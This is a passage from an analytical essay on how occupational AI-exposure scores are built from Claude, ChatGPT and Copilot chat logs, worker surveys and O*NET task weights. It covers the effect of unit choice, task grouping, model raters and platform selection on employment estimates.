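This doesn't imply that any worker uses AI for a quarter of their tasks. Suppose an occupation has 20 tasks, and five of them just pass the threshold. Five accounts are enough for each task, so the whole result could come from 25 people who each used Claude for one task, and none of them has to work in the occupation. If all 25 did work in it and did all 20 tasks, each would be using Claude for 5% of their tasks.

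A worker can also use AI for a much larger share of their tasks than the occupation's figure suggests. Someone who does only four of the 20 tasks, and uses AI for two of them, uses it for half of their tasks. In Anthropic's survey, people's estimates of how much of their work AI could do were systematically higher than the observed exposure of their occupations. Anthropic suggests one explanation is that not everybody does every task in an occupation, and adds that the survey disproportionately reached people who use AI more.

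The rise from 36% to 49% is also hard to interpret. When researchers combine reports, a task that passed the threshold once stays on the list, so more data can raise the figure even if nobody changes their habits. Larger samples have a similar effect because they let rarer tasks pass: fifteen conversations are 0.015% of a sample of 100,000 but 0.0015% of a million. Appel and colleagues met this problem when they used a million conversations to project AI's effect on productivity. Counting only tasks with at least 200 conversations, they projected that AI would add 1.8 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth. Including every task with at least 15 would have raised the projection to roughly 5 points.

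### ChatGPT and Copilot

Researchers at other companies have built similar measures with different rules. Bick and colleagues compare Anthropic's data with ChatGPT data from Chatterji and colleagues (2025) and Microsoft Copilot data from Tomlinson and colleagues (2025). The ChatGPT and Copilot measures both use O*NET's 332 intermediate work activities, which are broader than the task statements Anthropic uses.

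For ChatGPT, the unit is a single user message, which the classifier assigns to one activity using the ten preceding messages as context. For Copilot, as for Claude, the unit is a whole conversation, but a Copilot conversation can match several activities, with its weight split equally among them. The Copilot data also include separate scores for the user's goal and the AI's actions. In a chat about a jammed printer, the user's goal is to repair equipment, and the AI gives instructions. Bick and colleagues use the scores for the user's goal.

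The choice of unit can change the result considerably. According to Anthropic, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in its chat and Cowork products, but just one human prompt in Claude Code, which leaves more of the work to the AI. A researcher counting conversations would record one use in each case, while one counting messages would record 13 for chat and Cowork and one for Claude Code.

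### Why a chat share is not an adoption rate

The number of chats per use is one of the three quantities in the identity from Bick and colleagues, Cₜ = ωₜ × aₜ × nₜ. To derive it, imagine all the work in the economy as W separate pieces. A fraction ωₜ of them belong to task t, which makes Wωₜ pieces. People use AI for a fraction aₜ of those, or Wωₜaₜ pieces, and each takes nₜ chats. The task therefore generates Wωₜaₜnₜ chats. Dividing by the chats for all tasks cancels W and leaves the chat share:

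cₜ = ωₜaₜnₜ / Σₛ ωₛaₛnₛ

If people who have adopted AI for a task use it only some of the time, nₜ must be an average that includes the times they don't. The denominator is the same for every task, so a task's chat share is proportional to the product of its share of work, its adoption rate and its chats per use.

Suppose drafting letters makes up 10% of all work, 60% of the people who do it use AI, and each letter takes one chat. Fixing software makes up 2% of all work, 30% of the people who do it use AI, and each fix takes ten chats. Then

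0.10 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.02 × 0.3 × 10 = 0.06

The two tasks have equal chat shares, although the adoption rate for letters is twice as high. If a fix took 20 chats, software would have twice the chat share of letters, even though its adoption rate is half as high.

Chat shares can still be useful in combination with other data. If every task took the same number of chats, nₜ would cancel and the adoption rate would be

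aₜ = cₜā / ωₜ

where ā is the share of all work that people do with AI. A task with 15% of chats and 10% of work would have an adoption rate of 30% if people used AI for a fifth of all work. On the same assumption, the economy's total productivity gain is ā Σₜ cₜgₜ, where gₜ is the gain from using AI for task t. But neither ā nor ωₜ can come from a chat log alone.

### Chat logs against a worker survey

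Bick and colleagues' worker survey provides both missing quantities. They used it to calculate what share of AI use each of the 332 intermediate activities would have if every use took the same number of chats, then compared the results with the platforms' actual chat shares. The correlations were 0.11 for OpenAI, 0.34 for Anthropic and 0.10 for Microsoft. The platforms' chat shares were hardly better correlated with one another, at 0.38 between OpenAI and Anthropic, 0.26 between OpenAI and Microsoft, and 0.08 between Anthropic and Microsoft.

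A few very large activities account for much of the disagreement. The ten largest make up 46% of use in the Claude data, 53% in the ChatGPT data and 61% in the Copilot data, but only 22% in the survey. The following table shows the largest activity in each source.

| Intermediate work activity (shortened) | Claude | ChatGPT | Copilot | Survey | Workers in occupations that list it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
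| Editing written materials | 3.7% | 15.1% | 1.6% | 0.1% | 2.4% |
| Designing computer systems | 16.7% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 2.0% | 11.5% |
| Gathering information | 0.7% | 3.5% | 23.2% | 0.5% | 6.6% |
| Directing an organisation's operations | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.1% | 43.0% |

Far more than 2.4% of workers edit text, but in most occupations O*NET treats editing as part of a larger activity, such as preparing reports or drafting legal documents. A classifier given only a paragraph and a request to improve it cannot determine which larger activity the editing belongs to, so editing done for many different purposes is counted under "Edit written materials". Directing an organisation's operations, by contrast, is undercounted. People may do it with AI by brainstorming, analysing figures and writing memos, and each of those chats looks like a more basic activity.

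Bick and colleagues find further support in the pattern of squared differences between the chat and survey shares. Among activities with a larger share in the chats than in the survey, the top five account for 87% to 97% of the total squared difference. Among those with a smaller share, the top five account for only 53% to 55%. This pattern would be expected if a few generic labels absorb chats that belong to many specific ones. Part of the asymmetry is arithmetic, though, because no activity has more than 4.1% of use in the survey. None can therefore fall short by more than 4.1 percentage points, so any large excess must be offset by many small shortfalls.

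The correlations also exaggerate the disagreement. When Bick and colleagues compared only the ranking of the activities, the correlations with the survey rose to 0.40 for OpenAI, 0.57 for Anthropic and 0.35 for Microsoft, and the correlations among the platforms rose to between 0.62 and 0.69. The sources agree moderately well on which activities are more common but poorly on how much more common they are. Merging the 332 activities into 37 broader ones raised the ordinary correlations with the survey to 0.54 for both OpenAI and Anthropic, but only to 0.21 for Microsoft. Confusion between similar activities therefore explains only part of the gap.

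Factors other than misclassification could also explain the rest. The platforms have different users, who don't represent the workforce. The Claude data come from a March 2025 release, whereas the survey ran from August 2025 to May 2026. Bick and colleagues also had to convert Anthropic's task statements to intermediate activities, and they divided a task's share equally when it matched more than one. They don't claim to know how much each factor contributes.

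If generic labels do absorb this much, scores for whole occupations become less accurate too. Occupations whose O*NET lists contain editing or data analysis are credited with work that lawyers, managers and professors do. Bick and colleagues conclude that occupation shares built from chat logs are likely to be inaccurate, and they name observed exposure among the research that relies on such data. Observed exposure is partly protected because extra chats for a task that has already passed the threshold don't change it. But chats from people in other occupations can still lift a task over the threshold, and a task such as researching one's area of expertise can stay below it because its chats were counted under other tasks.

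Bick and colleagues suggest classifying chats by basic activity, such as writing, instead of forcing generic activities into occupations. They note that OpenAI's researchers have begun to label widely shared tasks as "generic". Such labels would describe the chats more accurately, but they would not produce a score for each occupation.

The survey has limits too. It relies on self-reports, and people may not notice AI built into other software, so Bick and colleagues treat their adoption figures as a lower bound. Respondents came from an online panel that is not a random sample, although the researchers matched it to the population on many characteristics. The survey also records whether people do an activity but not how much time they spend on it.

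The survey's most important limit for this comparison is that respondents could choose only from the ten activities shown for their occupation. A lawyer who edits contracts with ChatGPT every day could not report editing unless it was among the ten. Neither the survey's figure of 0.1% for editing nor the 15.1% for ChatGPT measures how much of people's work with AI is editing, because the first reflects how O*NET describes jobs and the second reflects a classifier's lack of context.

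## Does the score depend on how tasks are grouped, weighted and rated?

Editing makes up a far larger share of ChatGPT use than of AI use in the worker survey, partly because of how O*NET divides work into activities. Different boundaries between activities would change such figures even if nobody changed how they worked. Geographers have known since the 1930s that statistics about areas similarly depend on how the map is divided. They call this the modifiable areal unit problem.

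### Scale and boundaries

UCGIS's *Problems of Scale and Zoning*, a reference entry on geographic data, describes two ways that grouping can change results. A scale effect comes from merging small units into larger ones, and a zoning effect comes from moving the boundaries while keeping the number of units the same. Robinson's correlations showed a scale effect, since they were larger across divisions than across states.

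*The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem (MAUP)* (Wong, 2004) reports that 69.2% of residents in Washington, D.C., were non-white. A simple average of the percentages for the city's census tracts is 72.4%. The same average is 71.8% for block groups, the smaller areas that make up tracts, and 56.1% for ZIP codes, which have quite different boundaries. The residents are the same each time, but a simple average counts every area equally, regardless of population.

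Researchers have to divide up tasks and occupations, just as they do places. They can choose different scales, describing work with thousands of task statements or 41 general activities, and workers with 867 detailed occupations or 23 major groups. A zoning effect can be shown with four occupations of equal size and invented AI use scores: economists (70%), economics professors (60%), chemists (30%) and chemistry professors (20%). The SOC puts professors with other teachers, so the two scientific occupations average 50% and the two teaching occupations 40%. Grouping by subject instead gives 65% for economics and 25% for chemistry. There are still two groups, but the gap between them grows from 10 points to 40.

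Researchers also differ on whether to give large occupations more weight. Anthropic weights occupations by employment when it averages them into broad categories, while Mouchel and colleagues weight them equally when they compare major groups.

### 17,659 tasks or 41 activities

*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, a career-guidance paper from July 2026, scores the same 872 occupations at two very different scales. The researchers used 1.9 million Claude queries from one week in August 2025, which Anthropic had matched to a list of 17,659 tasks. They assumed that AI could do 80% of the most frequently requested tasks, 50% to 70% of less common ones, and 5% of the tasks with no queries, which made up 85% of the list. For 223 tasks that people mostly did together with Claude, they lowered the figure to 40%. They then averaged the tasks in each occupation with equal weights, which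 gave scores from 5% to 62%, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) of 10.8 percentage points.

For ChatGPT, public data covered only the 41 general activities. The researchers assumed that AI could do 30% of the four most common activities, and less of the others, down to 5% of the 18 least common. They then averaged the activities using O*NET's ratings of how important each one is to an occupation. The scores ranged only from 27% to 40%, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points.

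Coarse categories shrink differences because they give unlike tasks the same score. Suppose an analyst and an electrician both get information and handle objects. AI can do 80% of the analyst's information tasks, 10% of the electrician's, and 5% of either person's work with objects. If information makes up 60% of the analyst's job and 40% of the electrician's, the task-level scores are

analyst: 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 5 = 50%

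electrician: 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7%

Now suppose the data give only one figure for getting information, 45%, the average of 80% and 10%. The analyst's score falls to 29% and the electrician's rises to 21%. The gap between them shrinks from 43 points to 8, and what remains comes only from how much of each job consists of getting information. The scores no longer reflect that AI suits the analyst's information tasks far better than the electrician's.

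But the two sets of published scores differ in platform and weights as well as scale, and the researchers assumed lower values for the broad activities because they considered them less precise. The range from 5% to 30% is a third as wide as the range from 5% to 80%, so that choice alone might cut a standard deviation of 10.8 points to about 3.6, most of the way to 2.2. The ChatGPT scores also don't fit the stated method, since an average of values no higher than 30% cannot reach 40%.

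The researchers' final index is the simple average of the two scores. Because the ChatGPT scores hardly vary, the Claude scores largely determine which occupations rank highest.

A cleaner test would change the level of task detail and keep the platform the same. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* reports that Massenkoff and McCrory found occupation scores "somewhat sensitive" to this level, and that its own trials with Claude data gave a similar result. This is better evidence that the level of detail matters, but it doesn't establish how much of the difference between the Claude and ChatGPT scores is due to it.

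### How much should each task count?

Weighting tasks equally is the simplest choice, but it counts a yearly report as much as a task that fills every morning. Some researchers count O*NET's core tasks twice as heavily as supplemental ones, and others use its importance ratings, which run from 1 to 5. Importance is a poor substitute for time spent, since emergency landings are extremely important to a pilot's job but take up almost none of a pilot's working time. Massenkoff and McCrory had Claude estimate how long people spend on each task.

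Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, estimate time shares from O*NET's surveys instead. O*NET asks workers whether a task is part of their job and, if it is, how often they do it, with seven possible answers from yearly to hourly. Bouquet and Sheffi convert these answers to 1, 4, 24, 104, 260, 780 or 2,080 times a year. The average number of times a worker does task t in a year is then

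μₜ = Rₜ Σᵣ nᵣFₜᵣ

Here Rₜ is the share of workers who do the task at all, Fₜᵣ is the share of those workers who give answer r, and nᵣ is the number of times a year for that answer. Dividing by the total for all the occupation's tasks gives the weight:

wₜ = μₜ / Σₛ μₛ

Farm labour contractors, for example, supervise workers an estimated 471 times a year, or 24% of the total for their seven tasks. Transporting workers to sites accounts for 6%.

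Very different working patterns can produce similar averages. μₜ is 208 if one worker in ten does a task hourly and nobody else does it, and 260 if everyone does it once a day. The task gets a similar weight in both cases, although in the first it takes up nearly all of that one worker's time and none of the others'.

The choice of weights can reverse the order of two occupations. In this invented example, each has three tasks.

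| Occupation and task | AI score | Workers who do it | How often | Times a year | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technician: write reports | 1 | 100% | Twice a month | 24 | 2.8% |
| Technician: order supplies | 0.5 | 50% | Twice a week | 52 | 6.1% |
| Technician: prepare samples | 0 | 100% | Three times a day | 780 | 91.1% |
| Receptionist: answer emails | 1 | 80% | Three times a day | 624 | 37.5% |
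| Receptionist: greet guests | 0 | 100% | Three times a day | 780 | 46.9% |
| Receptionist: tidy the lobby | 0 | 100% | Once a day | 260 | 15.6% |

With equal weights, the technician scores 50% and the receptionist 33%. With the frequency weights, the technician scores only 6% and the receptionist 38%.

But these weights are shares of time only if every task takes equally long each time it is done. Suppose that writing a report takes an eight-hour day and every other task takes ten minutes. Each report then counts as much as 48 other tasks, the technician's score rises to 59%, and the technician again has the higher score.

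O*NET has no data on task duration, so Bouquet and Sheffi tested how much their assumption about it matters. When they counted non-routine tasks as taking twice as long as routine ones, the original weights still accounted for 86% of the variation in the new weights, but this fell to 56% when they counted them as taking five times as long. The original weights also correlate only moderately (0.31 to 0.56) with weights based on importance, on the share of workers who do a task, or on core status.

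Different weights don't always produce different scores, though. For an occupation with K tasks, the gap between a weighted and an equal average is

Σₜ wₜxₜ − x̄ = K × Cov(w, x)

where x̄ is the equal average and Cov(w, x) is the covariance between the tasks' weights and their AI scores. If people do high-scoring tasks about as often as low-scoring ones, the covariance is close to zero and the weights hardly matter. They matter greatly for the technician because the most frequent task is the one for which AI is no use.

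Reweighting tasks seems to change the overall pattern across occupations little. Massenkoff and McCrory reportedly found that their scores were insensitive to time weights. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* reports a correlation of 0.986 between importance-weighted and equally weighted scores in a 2018 index of how suitable tasks are for machine learning, although that comparison doesn't test time weights.

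In a wage analysis by Bouquet and Sheffi, the choice of task weights affected one result much more than another. They measured the share of each occupation's work that is routine, and under all four sets of weights they tried, an increase of one standard deviation in that share went with wages about 10% to 12% lower. They also measured specialisation, which is how far an occupation's work is concentrated in a few tasks. An increase of one standard deviation in specialisation went with wages about 6% higher under their frequency weights but about 4% lower under importance weights. An occupation's AI score is a weighted average, like the routine share, so it should usually be fairly robust to the choice of weights. Specialisation is a property of the weights themselves, so a study of how AI use concentrates in an occupation's main tasks would be similarly sensitive to that choice.

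### Who rates the tasks?

Exposure scores also depend on how each task is rated, which researchers now commonly leave to a language model. Mouchel and colleagues had seven openly available models rate 18,796 occupation-task pairs. In some versions of the procedure, they gave the models context: relevant news and research, information about the workplace, and instructions to break the task into parts and find the one that takes up most of the time. In some, they also calibrated the scores by weighting the models so that their combined ratings came closer to recorded Claude use.

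| Version | US workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 ratings from 2023 | 36.2 million (27.7%) |
| Seven models, no context, uncalibrated | 69.0 million (52.8%) |
| Seven models, no context, calibrated | 49.9 million (38.2%) |
| Seven models, context, uncalibrated | 39.0 million (29.9%) |
| Seven models, context, calibrated | 30.1 million (23.0%) |

Calibration lowers the count partly because about 92% of tasks in the Claude data have a score of zero. The procedure therefore gives more weight to models that rate tasks low, and the most conservative of the seven models received just over half of the total weight.

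The count is even more sensitive to how much credit researchers choose to give tasks that AI could speed up only with additional software. Eloundou and colleagues gave them half credit. The calibrated index puts 8.6 million workers above 0.5 if such tasks get no credit and 45.0 million if they get full credit. The range for the 2023 ratings is wider, from 5.5 million to 74.1 million. Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle how much credit is right, because it depends on how much unrealised potential an index should include.

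The order of occupations is steadier. The rank correlation between the calibrated index and the 2023 ratings is 0.92 when tasks that need more software get half credit, but 0.54 when they get none. Individual scores can change a lot even when the correlation is high. Court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21, and paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86.

In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026) had nine models from three companies rate 44 work activities in each of 25 British occupational groups, changing only the model and keeping the instructions the same. They combined the ratings using workers' answers about how important each activity was in their job. The rank correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.92, but the share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, depending on the model.

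They also measured how consistently the activities were ranked when one part of the procedure changed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Running the same model again gave 0.96 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.89 for GPT-4o. Rewording the instructions gave 0.85. Switching between versions of Google's models gave 0.75 and switching between companies gave 0.76, so updating a model can change the ranking as much as using a competitor's. In a separate test, they raised the time saving that counts as exposure from a quarter to a half. The share of jobs scoring above 0.5 fell from 29% to 4%, but the rank correlation between the two sets of worker scores was still 0.91.

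Such disagreement doesn't always affect a study's conclusions. Henseke and colleagues found that after 2022, pay in occupations at the 75th percentile of exposure fell by about 2% relative to pay in those at the 25th. The estimate was nearly the same with all nine models. The decline had begun before ChatGPT, however, so the estimate isn't evidence that AI caused the decline.

With all nine models, new job adverts in more exposed occupations fell relative to those in less exposed ones. But more exposed occupations also tend to have more people working from home (the correlation is 0.82). When the researchers allowed for this, seven models gave a significant increase in adverts and two gave a small decrease. Someone who had used only one model could therefore have reported either a clear rise or no change. Exposure and remote work overlap so much in these data that the adjusted estimate depends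 on finer distinctions between occupations, where the models disagree.

### Rankings, levels and workers

Which choices matter most depends on what the score is for. Counts of exposed workers depend mainly on the definition of exposure and the model that rates it, and changing either can move the exposed share of the workforce from a small minority to a large one. Rankings of occupations are usually less sensitive to these choices, so Henseke and colleagues use only percentile ranks in their analyses of pay and adverts. This is a sensible precaution, but ranks cannot be used to count exposed workers. The main risk in ranking is using categories so broad that most occupations look alike. Task weights seem to matter least in comparisons across hundreds of occupations, but they can be decisive for a single one.

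None of these tests measures how much AI use differs among workers in the same detailed occupation. Henseke and colleagues come closest, because their scores vary with the activities each worker considers important. Workers with higher scores were more likely to report using AI, even when compared with others in the same major occupational group. But those groups are very broad, and each activity has the same rating for everyone within each of the 25 occupational groups. Two accountants who give the same answers about their activities therefore get the same score, even if only one of them has used AI.

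## Whose AI use do the chat logs record?

Chatbot users are not a cross-section of the workforce, so their conversations can misrepresent how an occupation uses AI, however carefully researchers group, weight and rate its tasks. Platform selection is the difference between the people and tasks seen on a platform and those in the workforce. In *Who Uses AI?*, Michelle Yin and Burhan Ogut (2026) measure how much this selection affects research on AI and jobs and propose a correction. They show convincingly that estimates change with the platform data, but the correction has serious problems.

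### Which occupations, and which tasks

Yin and Ogut separate two margins of selection. One is which occupations appear on the platform. They measure it by dividing an occupation's share of conversations by its share of employment:

ψ = share of conversations / share of employment

If ψ is 1, an occupation has as many conversations as expected for its size. The table gives the shares for six of the 22 major groups. The conversations date from February 2026. Enterprise conversations reach Claude through its API, the interface that companies use to build Claude into their own software. The last column comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, a national online survey, conducted in August and November 2024.

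| Major group | Share of employment | Share of consumer Claude chats | Share of enterprise Claude chats | Workers who used AI at work in the past week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 3.4% | 32.3% | 51.7% | 46.3% |
| Management | 7.1% | 4.3% | 3.4% | 46.8% |
| Education and library | 5.8% | 13.5% | 3.1% | 34.0% |
| Office and administrative support | 11.8% | 9.4% | 17.6% | 19.5% |
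| Transportation and material moving | 8.9% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 12.6% |
| Food preparation and serving | 8.8% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 7.5% |

For computer and mathematical occupations, ψ is about 9.4 among consumers and 15 among enterprises. Yin and Ogut put it at 0.13 for transportation, which makes the range across major groups about 72-fold. But the shares in the table give a ψ of about 0.02 for transportation, which makes the range several hundredfold.

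ψ reflects real differences in AI use as well as the selection it is meant to measure. The Technology Policy Institute's *Measuring AI Intensity by Occupation* uses the same kind of ratio to show how intensively people in each occupation use Claude. The ratio is 12 for writers, 5.5 for postsecondary teachers, 0.7 for lawyers and 0.3 for schoolteachers.

Differences in actual AI use can explain only part of the gaps between occupations in the chat logs. Managers are as likely as computing workers to use AI at work, but management occupations have about a sixteenth as many consumer Claude conversations per job as computing occupations. Some of this difference may come from which chatbot people choose and how many conversations they have. Of the people in the survey who used AI at work, 73% used ChatGPT and 12% used Claude. The classifier must also account for some of the difference, because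 it assigns many of managers' chats to other occupations.

The chat logs also depend on which tasks people bring to the platform. Appel and colleagues found, for example, that people use Claude for tasks that require more skill than those in the broader economy. Yin and Ogut define θ for each task as its share of an occupation's conversations divided by its share of the occupation's working time.

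The two margins enter one equation. If E is an occupation's true exposure and M is the score from the platform, then

M = ψE + η + u

In words, the measured score is true exposure multiplied by the occupation's representation on the platform, plus an error from the choice of tasks (η), plus random noise (u). If wₜ is task t's share of working time and xₜ is its AI score, the error from the choice of tasks is

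η = ψ Σₜ (θₜ − 1)wₜxₜ

Suppose an occupation has two tasks and AI can do only one of them, which takes 40% of working time. True exposure is then 0.4. The occupation has twice as many conversations as its size would suggest, and 90% of them are about that task. Then ψ is 2, θ for the task is 0.9 / 0.4 = 2.25, and the measured score is 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. Of this, 0.8 is ψE and 1.0 is η.

More conversations from the same sort of users would reduce the noise but would not remove this error, because ψ and η would stay the same. The logs also leave out people who have lost their jobs to AI. Yin and Ogut therefore expect platform data to be better at capturing AI that helps workers than AI that replaces them.

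### One regression, ten measures

To find out how much the choice of platform data matters, Yin and Ogut ran the same regression with ten exposure measures. They used 13.1 million person-year records from the American Community Survey, a large annual household survey, covering 2015 to 2024 and 553 occupations. In outline, the regression is

employed = occupation + state + year + β × (exposure, if after 2022) + personal characteristics

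The coefficient β shows how employment changed after ChatGPT's release in occupations one standard deviation more exposed to AI, relative to other occupations. It is meant to test the measures, not to estimate AI's effect on employment.

The table gives results, in percentage points of employment, for eight of the ten measures. It omits the other two because they are reweighted versions of others. "Anthropic composite" is the version of observed exposure they use.

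| Exposure measure | 2015–2024 | Without 2020 and 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic composite | −0.139 | −0.003 |
| Anthropic composite, February 2026 chats | −0.155 | −0.001 |
| Consumer Claude chats, December 2024 | −0.116 | −0.017 |
| Consumer Claude chats, August 2025 | −0.163 | −0.072 |
| Consumer Claude chats, February 2026 | −0.222 | −0.162 |
| Enterprise Claude chats, August 2025 | −0.144 | −0.062 |
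| Enterprise Claude chats, February 2026 | −0.152 | −0.061 |
| Microsoft Copilot | −0.191 | −0.161 |

Over the full period, the largest estimate is 1.9 times the smallest, and both come from consumer Claude data, collected fourteen months apart. Both use the same employment records, which end in 2024, so a researcher who downloaded the later release would report nearly twice the fall in employment from the same records. Between the two releases, 42% of occupations moved to a different quarter of the exposure ranking.

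Checks on a single platform's data would not reveal whether the results depend on who uses that platform. Massenkoff and McCrory report that the ranking of occupations by observed exposure hardly changes when they vary how they construct the measure, but every version uses data from Claude users.

The eight measures don't cover the same occupations, so the number of records in each regression varies from 8.6 million to 12.3 million, which may explain some of the differences between estimates. The estimates are less certain than you would expect from 13 million records, because everyone in an occupation has the same exposure. The main results allow for similarities among people in the same state. In an older check that allowed for similarities within the 22 major occupational groups instead, none of the nine estimates was statistically significant.

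Yin and Ogut also built the composite separately from consumer and enterprise conversations. For August 2025, November 2025 and February 2026, the consumer estimates were −0.087, −0.098 and −0.076, and the enterprise estimates were +0.015, +0.041 and +0.055. Whether the estimate indicates falling or rising employment therefore depends on which Claude customers supplied the data, although none of the enterprise estimates is statistically distinguishable from zero, and the table's estimates for plain chat shares are negative for both channels. These results are stronger evidence that the channel affects the estimate than that the two channels have opposite effects.

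The API and Claude.ai differ in how they are used as well as in who uses them. Appel and colleagues found that 77% of business uses through the API followed automation patterns, compared with about 50% on Claude.ai. Businesses used the API more for coding and office work, while people used Claude.ai more for education and writing. Switching channels therefore changes both the mix of tasks and the share of use that is automated.

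### Trends before ChatGPT

Estimates of this kind describe AI's effect only if more and less exposed occupations followed similar trends before ChatGPT. Yin and Ogut's statements about this appear to conflict. They write in a note to a graph of yearly estimates that the pre-ChatGPT coefficients are statistically indistinguishable from zero for all seven measures shown. But they report in their robustness section that six of the ten measures fail a joint test for earlier trends, and in an appendix that six of seven do.

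The joint tests are the more informative evidence, and they suggest that most of the measures were picking up differences in employment that predate ChatGPT. A set of coefficients can fail a joint test even if each one is indistinguishable from zero, but that is an unlikely explanation here because the test statistics run as high as 23.7.

The pandemic is probably one reason. Anthropic found that unemployment rose much more in 2020 among less exposed workers, who were more likely to have in-person jobs. Because the years before 2023 include this unusually bad period for less exposed workers, their recovery can look like a loss for exposed workers.

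Leaving out 2020 and 2021 moves the estimate for the Anthropic composite from −0.139 to −0.003. It also changes the comparison between channels. The estimates become +0.006, +0.048 and +0.069 for the consumer versions of the composite, and −0.042, −0.047 and +0.025 for the enterprise versions. The two channels therefore have opposite signs for two of the three dates and the same sign for the other.

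Without the pandemic years, the coefficients in Yin and Ogut's appendix range from −0.001 to −0.162. These don't support their claim that the spread between measures barely changes, with the largest estimate 1.8 times the smallest. The main finding, that results depend on the platform data, still holds and even looks stronger. But the estimate for the composite, one of the two that the correction starts from, does not hold.

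### Reweighting to the workforce

The correction is to divide each occupation's score by ψ:

M/ψ = E + η/ψ + u/ψ

Reweighting would recover true exposure exactly if people's choice of tasks and random noise added no error. In the employment regression, it shrinks the estimate for the Anthropic composite by 93%, from −0.139 to −0.010, and the one for Copilot by 42%, from −0.191 to −0.110. All ten estimates are negative, and with these two reweighted measures included, the largest in magnitude is 22 times the smallest, rather than 1.9 times.

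Yin and Ogut also applied the correction to the relationship between observed exposure and the government's projections of job growth from 2024 to 2034. Before reweighting, projected growth is 0.70 percentage points lower for each standard deviation of exposure. After reweighting, it is 0.38 points lower, a reduction of 45%. Replacing the composite has a larger effect. With scores from Copilot, projected growth is 1.50 points lower per standard deviation. With scores from ChatGPT, it is 1.74 points higher, although the ChatGPT data distinguish only five broad groups of occupations. With adoption rates from the Real-Time Population Survey, it is 1.67 points higher.

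The last result matters because platform selection cannot explain it. Projected growth is better in occupations where more workers say they use AI, but worse in those with higher observed exposure. The two measures may capture different things, since observed exposure gives extra weight to automation and an adoption rate doesn't.

Yin and Ogut attribute the difference between 93% and 42% in the employment regression to Copilot's users being closer to the workforce. This difference is weak support for their theory because it comes from only two measures. They also judge how representative the users are by the correlation between an occupation's score and its share of employment, which is 0.33 for Copilot. But there is no reason to expect people in larger occupations to use AI more. By this standard, the adoption rates from the worker survey would be less representative than Copilot, because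 their correlation with employment is −0.17.

The 93% reduction also depends on the pandemic years. Without them, the composite is already near zero before reweighting (−0.003), and reweighting moves it further from zero, to −0.020.

### Does the division fit the scores?

Dividing by ψ makes no sense for a plain chat share. If M is an occupation's share of conversations, then

M/ψ = share of conversations × (share of employment / share of conversations) = share of employment

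The result contains no information about AI. Yin and Ogut acknowledge this and don't use reweighted chat shares in their regressions, but they compare chat shares with employment shares in a simulation of a $10 billion retraining fund. Dividing the money in proportion to Claude conversations sends $3.87 billion to occupations with above-median wages and many graduates. Dividing it by employment sends more to sales, transport and food preparation, so these occupations would lose out if a government used chat shares as a guide to training needs. Dividing by employment isn't necessarily better, because it would fund every large occupation whether or not AI affected it.

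The composite should do better, since it also includes ratings of what AI can do and estimates of working time. But employment still strongly affects the scores after the division. Statistical assistants, computer programmers, database administrators and actuaries are among the highest-scoring occupations before reweighting, while customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers are near the top afterwards. Yin and Ogut explain that these latter occupations have many workers and few conversations. This mismatch is a reason to distrust the platform's evidence about cashiers, and their high score after reweighting doesn't show that AI can do much of their work.

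Dividing by ψ would be justified if the original score had been multiplied by ψ, as the equation assumes. Observed exposure is not calculated that way, because extra conversations don't raise the score once a task has passed the threshold of use. Suppose two occupations both have observed exposure of 40%, but the first has twice as many conversations as its size would suggest and the second has half as many. Dividing by ψ changes their scores to 20% and 80%, so the occupation whose workers appear less often on the platform now scores much higher.

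In a table note, Yin and Ogut describe the composite as the product of the AI rating, working time and each task's share of its occupation's conversations. Those shares add up to 1 in every occupation, however many conversations it has, so this formula doesn't contain ψ either.

Platform selection affects observed exposure through the threshold. If few people in an occupation use Claude, the occupation's tasks may not pass the threshold, and its score can be zero. Dividing by ψ leaves a zero unchanged, so the correction does nothing for the occupations where selection is most likely to have hidden AI use.

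Scores on the reweighted composite are also very uneven. The average is 0.006, with a standard deviation of 0.033, but the highest is 0.461, almost 14 standard deviations above the average. A few occupations can therefore strongly influence a regression that uses this measure, and the fall from −0.139 to −0.010 may show only that the reweighted composite is a poor measure of exposure.

### The bounds

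Reweighting doesn't remove the error from the choice of tasks, so Yin and Ogut treat the original and reweighted estimates as the two ends of a range, rather than presenting the reweighted estimate as the true effect. For employment, the range is a fall of 0.01 to 0.14 percentage points for each standard deviation of exposure. For projected job growth, it is a fall of 0.38 to 0.70 points.

The range relies on the assumption that selection within occupations biases the estimate in the same direction as selection between them, and that it doesn't reverse the order of the original and reweighted estimates. Yin and Ogut find this plausible because early users might choose high-payoff tasks both across occupations and within them.

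The opposite is also plausible. Suppose AI could help with 80% of a programmer's working time and 5% of a cook's. Programmers are heavily represented on the platform, and this selection between occupations exaggerates the gap between the two. But almost all Claude use is for tasks that a language model could speed up. If nearly all of both groups' conversations are about such tasks, θ for those tasks is about 1.25 for programmers and 20 for cooks. Selection within occupations then narrows the gap by making cooks look almost as exposed as programmers.

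Nobody has measured θ for the workforce, so the data cannot settle the matter. Conversation logs show that the mix of tasks within occupations shifts over time. Between August and November 2025, the average rank correlation between an occupation's old and new task shares was 0.68. It was 0.86 over the next three months, when Anthropic launched no major product. But these changes over time don't show how the mix on the platform differs from the mix at work.

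Yin and Ogut try to separate the two margins by repeating the employment regression with five releases of Claude data. Reweighting roughly halves the gap between the highest and lowest estimates, from 0.037 to 0.018, and they attribute the remainder to the choice of tasks and differences in classification. The smaller gap is weak evidence about either margin, because reweighting moves all the estimates close to zero, which would narrow the gap anyway. In relative terms, the estimates vary more after reweighting, with the largest seven times the smallest, compared with 1.4 times before.

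There is a more basic problem with the range for employment. Yin and Ogut assume that the platform score is unrelated to any other cause of changes in employment. They also convert every measure to standard deviations. Under these conditions, the estimate from a very large sample would be

estimated effect = Cov(Y, M) / SD(M) = true effect × r

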